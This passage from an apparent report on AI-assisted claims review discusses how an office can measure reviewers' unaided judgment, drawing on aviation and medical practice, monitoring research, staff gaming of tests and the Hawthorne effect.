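Withholding the AI in 400 cases a week would lead to about 44 more wrong decisions, because reviewers are initially 11 percentage points less accurate without it. Customers didn't agree to these extra errors so that the office could measure its staff's judgment.

The office can avoid most of this harm by hiding the AI's recommendation from the reviewer. She records her own decision, and the software compares it with the recommendation before the customer hears anything. At the disagreement rate in the earlier example, the two would differ in 120 of the 400 cases. A colleague who sees both answers then decides those cases. If the colleague handles disagreements as well as the typical reviewer, accuracy returns to 81%, but the office has 120 extra decisions to make each week. Reviewers may take less care if they know a colleague will settle disagreements,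 and the method works only when a decision can wait.

This problem is harder for airlines, because pilots practise with passengers on board. After an analysis found more errors in manual handling, the US aviation regulator's *Manual Flight Operations* (FAA, 2013) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload is low. The European regulator's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (EASA, 2025) is more cautious. It advises airlines to consider factors such as weather, traffic and the crew's experience when choosing conditions for manual flying, and to monitor flight data for signs that it is making flights less precise.

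The claims office could likewise exclude urgent claims, such as those from families who have lost their homes, and suspend withholding if errors rise too far. It would then have to use closed files to measure how well reviewers handle urgent claims without the AI. It should also log how much unaided work each person does. Gan and Gan report that a 2016 US government audit found the FAA poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually, three years after the agency had encouraged them to do so.

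Medicine has less experience to draw on. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, a clinical review, recommends that doctors set aside time to practise without AI. But *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that directly measured whether clinicians' unaided performance had changed after they used AI, so there is little evidence on how much this would help.

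### Surveillance and gaming

Reviewers may see this as surveillance, and research on workplace monitoring supports some of their concerns. Ravid, Tomczak and colleagues (2022) pooled 94 samples with 23,461 people and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance, and monitored workers reported more stress. But in *The Invisible Eye*, a study of call centres, employees assessed at shorter intervals handled calls better.

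How an employer uses the results seems to affect how workers feel about being monitored. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre. They felt less autonomous and more inclined to resist when an algorithm monitored them than when a person did, but the difference shrank when the purpose was to help them develop rather than to evaluate them. Real employees might be less trusting. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* reports that workers who understand how their employer monitors them and uses the data are more satisfied and find the monitoring fairer.

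The claims office should therefore tell staff about the tests in advance, publish results only for the team as a whole, and keep them out of decisions about pay. Individual catch rates are also far too imprecise for ranking colleagues. Each reviewer gets 52 seeded errors in six months, so her catch rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. However, a reviewer who caught none of the 52 would clearly need help.

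Some people will still try to beat the tests. Houston's laboratory gave analysts a gift card for correctly spotting a mock case and charged them a dollar for a wrong guess. It then used their explanations to make later cases more realistic. In the claims office, a reviewer could secretly use another AI on withheld cases. If the team does much better on these cases than in a supervised test, secret AI use is one possible reason.

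Reviewers could also avoid mistakes by refusing to commit. Houston's firearms examiners made no false matches or exclusions, but they called 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite answer "inconclusive". Some of the evidence was deliberately poor, so this was often the correct response. Still, the claims office should count how often reviewers pass a claim to someone else, or excessive caution could look like good judgment.

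### Behaving differently when watched

People often do better when they know someone is watching. In *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, staff in a Brazilian intensive care unit cleaned their hands on 64.7% of the occasions that human observers recorded in one phase of the study. An electronic system recorded a rate of 40.3% when no observer was present. Hospitals can also prepare for an inspection. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* describes a hospital whose performance rose before an accreditation survey and dropped immediately afterwards.

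The size of this effect varies widely. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* cites gaps of 7 to 34 percentage points between open and hidden observation. People can easily improve their hand washing for an afternoon, but a reviewer can't suddenly acquire the knowledge to judge a difficult claim. She can still read the file more carefully, so an announced test probably shows something near her best work.

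The plan deals with this by using tests that reviewers can't recognise. They don't know which recommendations contain planted errors or which ordinary files the experts will read. They can tell when the AI has been withheld, but with ten such cases every week, they will probably come to treat them as routine.

### Starting without a baseline

If the AI is already in use, the office can recover part of the baseline from old files, as described earlier. It can also start measuring now to follow the trend. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) proposes repeatedly testing workers on tasks without AI to estimate how fast their skill fades when they rely heavily on AI and how much they learn when they stay involved.

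The office could make that trend more informative with a small experiment. For six months, it would withhold the AI in 20% of cases for ten randomly chosen reviewers and in 5% for the other 30. If the ten do better on the next unaided test, the extra practice has probably helped. With groups this small, only a large difference would be convincing, but the office would have some evidence about whether the extra practice is worth the time.
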